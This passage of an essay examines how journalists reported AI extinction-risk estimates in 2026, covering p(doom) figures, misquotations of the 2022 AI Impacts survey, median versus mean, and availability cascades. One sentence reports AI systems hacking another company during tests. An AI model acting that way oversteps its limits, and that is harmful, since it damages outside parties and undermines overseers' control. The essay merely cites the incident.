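In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) argues that most non-technical people, including journalists, hear "10%" from an "alignment science lead" and assume it is an expert estimate based on evidence, like an epidemiologist's during the Covid pandemic. Gold wants AI researchers to explain how things could go wrong and leave out the percentage. Shendruk similarly calls a famous expert's p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign", backed by reputation instead of data.

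The objection applies more to some of Hubinger's claims than to others. He is well placed to know whether Anthropic has a plan for aligning superintelligence, but the chance that everyone dies also depends on biology, infrastructure and how governments react, which are outside his speciality. Although the percentage in his post was easier to put in a headline, his remark about the missing plan was probably more informative.

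Critics also held the researchers' short careers against them. Gold notes that Hubinger graduated from college in 2019. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduces a reply in which the political scientist Ian Bremmer expressed surprise that Coxon could be so definite after "six weeks on the job". Bremmer's figure leaves out most of the three years Coxon had spent on similar work. A short career is a reason to want more evidence from someone, but only a weak sign that they are wrong.

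Leaving the number out could also mislead readers. Axios' editors called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", but thought the public, and especially members of Congress, needed to know that AI's creators saw catastrophe as possible. A reporter can establish what Hubinger believes, even though nobody can establish whether he is right. Coxon claimed that executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press and express more fear in private. If that's true, a newspaper that printed only the softened language would misrepresent what they believe.

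Replacing the number with words would lose information too. The CIA analyst Sherman Kent found in the 1950s that colleagues who had all approved the phrase "serious possibility" took it to mean anything from 20% to 80%. A reader told that Hubinger saw a "serious risk" of extinction could not tell whether he meant 1% or 50%.

Gold is right that a warning can attract attention without a percentage, since Coxon's own post had 169 million views by mid-September. But Hubinger's reply probably helped, and Axios wrote that it had made the warning "vastly more explosive". The simplest improvement would be for reporters to print Hubinger's estimate with the word "personally" and the ten-year period, and to ask him how he arrived at it.

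### "Half of AI researchers"

The 2022 survey that Nolan cited was already the source of one of the best-known misquotations about AI risk. AI Impacts contacted 4,271 researchers, and 738 (17%) replied. It asked 162 of the respondents, chosen at random, how likely it was that human inability to control AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Half of those 162 put the chance at 10% or more.

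In the spring of 2023 several well-known writers and speakers turned this into a claim about the whole field. They included Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who campaign for safer technology, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the physicist Max Tegmark. In each version, half of the group gave some outcome at least a 10% chance, and the table shows what that outcome was.

| Version | Whose opinion | What might happen |
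|---|---|---|
| Survey, 2022 | 162 randomly assigned respondents | Inability to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment |
| Harris and Raskin, in a talk, March 2023 | AI researchers | Inability to control AI causes extinction |
| Harari, Harris and Raskin, in *The New York Times*, March 2023 | Over 700 academics and researchers | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment |
| Tegmark, in *Time*, April 2023 | AI researchers | AI causes extinction |

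Harris and Raskin's talk left out disempowerment, the newspaper article left out the words about control, and Tegmark's version left out both. Omitting the words about control probably mattered most, because AI Impacts had asked another group of respondents about extinction or disempowerment from AI in general, and their median was 5%. An accurate short version would have been that half of respondents gave at least a 5% chance of one of these outcomes.

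Only about a fifth of respondents answered each question, mostly because AI Impacts showed each one to a random subset of them. Some critics who checked the claim wrongly assumed that the rest had refused to answer. Random assignment makes a result less precise but doesn't bias it. With 162 answers, the margin of error is about eight percentage points, so if all 738 respondents had received the question about control, between 42% and 58% of them would probably have given an answer of at least 10%.

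The critics' better argument was that 83% of the researchers contacted never replied to the survey. Reporters who write "half of AI researchers" are assuming, without saying so, that the people who didn't reply would have answered like those who did.

### The median or the mean

Newspapers again had more than one figure to choose from in January 2024, when Grace and colleagues published the 2023 survey. According to Scientific American, the headlines were all variations on the claim that researchers think there is a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. That was the median answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment, and the mean was 16%.

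A few high answers can pull a mean far above the median. Suppose ten researchers answer 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 72%. Their median is 5% and their mean is 16%. If the highest answer were 92% instead of 72%, the mean would rise to 18% and the median would stay the same.

The median better suits a story about what a typical researcher believes. The mean is more useful to someone who thinks each researcher is equally likely to be right and wants a single probability to plan with, because it reflects how worried the most worried researchers are. Neither is dishonest, but a reader who sees only "5%" will get a very different impression of the same answers than one who sees only "16%".

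Both figures also leave out how much respondents disagreed. "Researchers think there's a 5% chance" sounds like a consensus, but many respondents gave 1% or less and many others gave 20% or more. Reporting the share who gave at least 10%, which was 47% on this question, would have shown readers that the field was split.

These two episodes pushed public impressions in opposite directions. Campaigners in 2023 picked the question with the higher answers, while reporters in 2024 mostly picked the median, the lower of two averages, perhaps simply because Grace and colleagues emphasised it.

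### How attention picks speakers

Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, but more senior people had given similar warnings to much smaller audiences. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Coxon's post with one by Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence until May 2024. Leike's post drew 6.1 million views. When Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, his warning that "the world is in peril" drew about 1 million views in two days.

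Lichtenberg thinks the audience had changed. By September, most Americans opposed having a data centre built near them, and politicians in both parties had turned against the industry. Lambert points to AI systems that had hacked another company during tests, and to OpenAI's mathematical breakthroughs. He doubts that anyone, including Coxon, knew the post would spread so far.

Repetition can then make a claim seem more believable, which leads people to repeat it to others. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call this an availability cascade. Lichtenberg notes that a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so Coxon's huge audience is not evidence for or against his being right. Cantrill worries that the number of frightened experts becomes "its own kind of evidence", even when many of them got the fear from one another.

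The Associated Press also distorted the size of the audience when it reported that Coxon's posts had reached more than 100 million people. X counts views, and one person can view a post several times.

Reporters also tend to call people who have already appeared in the news. Suppose 90 researchers put the risk at 5% and 10 put it at 50%, for an average of 9.5%. If reporters are five times as likely to quote someone who says 50%, the average quoted estimate is 21%. If other reporters then choose sources from those stories with the same preference, the average rises to 38%, even though nobody has been misquoted or changed their estimate.

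Very low estimates can be newsworthy too, particularly from someone as eminent as Yann LeCun. A reporter covering a disagreement may quote one researcher who puts the risk at 50% and another who puts it at 0.01%, and leave out one who puts it at 5%. Coverage would then overstate the spread of opinion more than it overstates the average estimate.

Podcasts and live interviews add some pressure to produce a number. Amodei dislikes the term p(doom) and Hinton calls such estimates wild guesses, but each has given one. They might have preferred to talk about what could go wrong, but other reporters repeat the figure. A guest who refuses to give a number is less useful to an interviewer and may not be invited back. Attention can also build from one programme to the next. On the day Coxon resigned, Joe Rogan's podcast released an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, whose estimate is 70%.

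The most quoted experts may not be the most accurate. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that the experts the media consulted most were less accurate than their more obscure colleagues. Experts who explained everything with one big idea tended to predict poorly, and they also gave the confident, simple answers that make a good interview.

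Tetlock's result is a good reason not to treat fame as a sign of accuracy, but a weak reason to think that any particular celebrity is wrong. It doesn't show whether famous people's estimates of AI risk are too high or too low, because a famous sceptic who is certain that AI is harmless has the same advantages on television as a famous pessimist. Tetlock's experts were also predicting events such as elections and wars, whose outcomes he could check.

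### Whether coverage favours sceptics

Sceptics got plenty of coverage after Coxon's resignation. Semafor published Chivers's article about pioneers reaffirming the warning, and one day later it published *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself* (Albergotti, 2026), which argues that blindly believing the warnings means missing real risks such as economic upheaval. Sharp wrote that "some people are just crazy" and proposed treating the leading AI companies' staff as fringe activists. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball called extinction a story that the AI industry had imposed.

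Several of these pieces are columns or blog posts, whose writers can dismiss an idea without interviewing anyone who holds it. The news stories mostly repeated the alarming figure. People who read only the news stories might therefore have thought that experts agreed on a substantial risk, while those who read only the columns might have thought that hardly anyone serious believed in it.

The balance of views also varied between news reports. Four of the five people whose estimates appear in Axios' explainer put the risk at 10% or more, compared with fewer than half of the researchers in the 2023 survey on most versions of the question. Scientific American's article about that survey, by contrast, quoted four critics and one defender, Katja Grace. Its headline states as fact that the survey exaggerates apocalyptic risks, but the subheading says only that the survey "may have been biased".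 One of the critics, Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face, had not taken part because she generally ignores requests for work from strangers. She guessed that the respondents would include more junior people and more people keen to have their voices heard.

Sceptical reporters can misuse surveys as easily as alarmed reporters can. A headline saying that only 3% of AI researchers believe in the danger, based on the open question Cian O'Donovan and colleagues asked, would be as misleading as one about "half of AI researchers".

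Sorting people into alarmed and dismissive camps also hides those who fear AI disasters other than extinction. Newport doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, but thinks companies are recklessly giving them powerful hacking tools. Lambert considers the probability of extinction too low to be worth discussing, but takes AI-assisted biological attacks and attacks on critical infrastructure seriously. He complains that the September uproar left little room for people who believe in AI risks but don't worry about extinction. His p(doom) would be close to zero, and reporting it would tell readers nothing about the disasters he thinks are worth preparing for.
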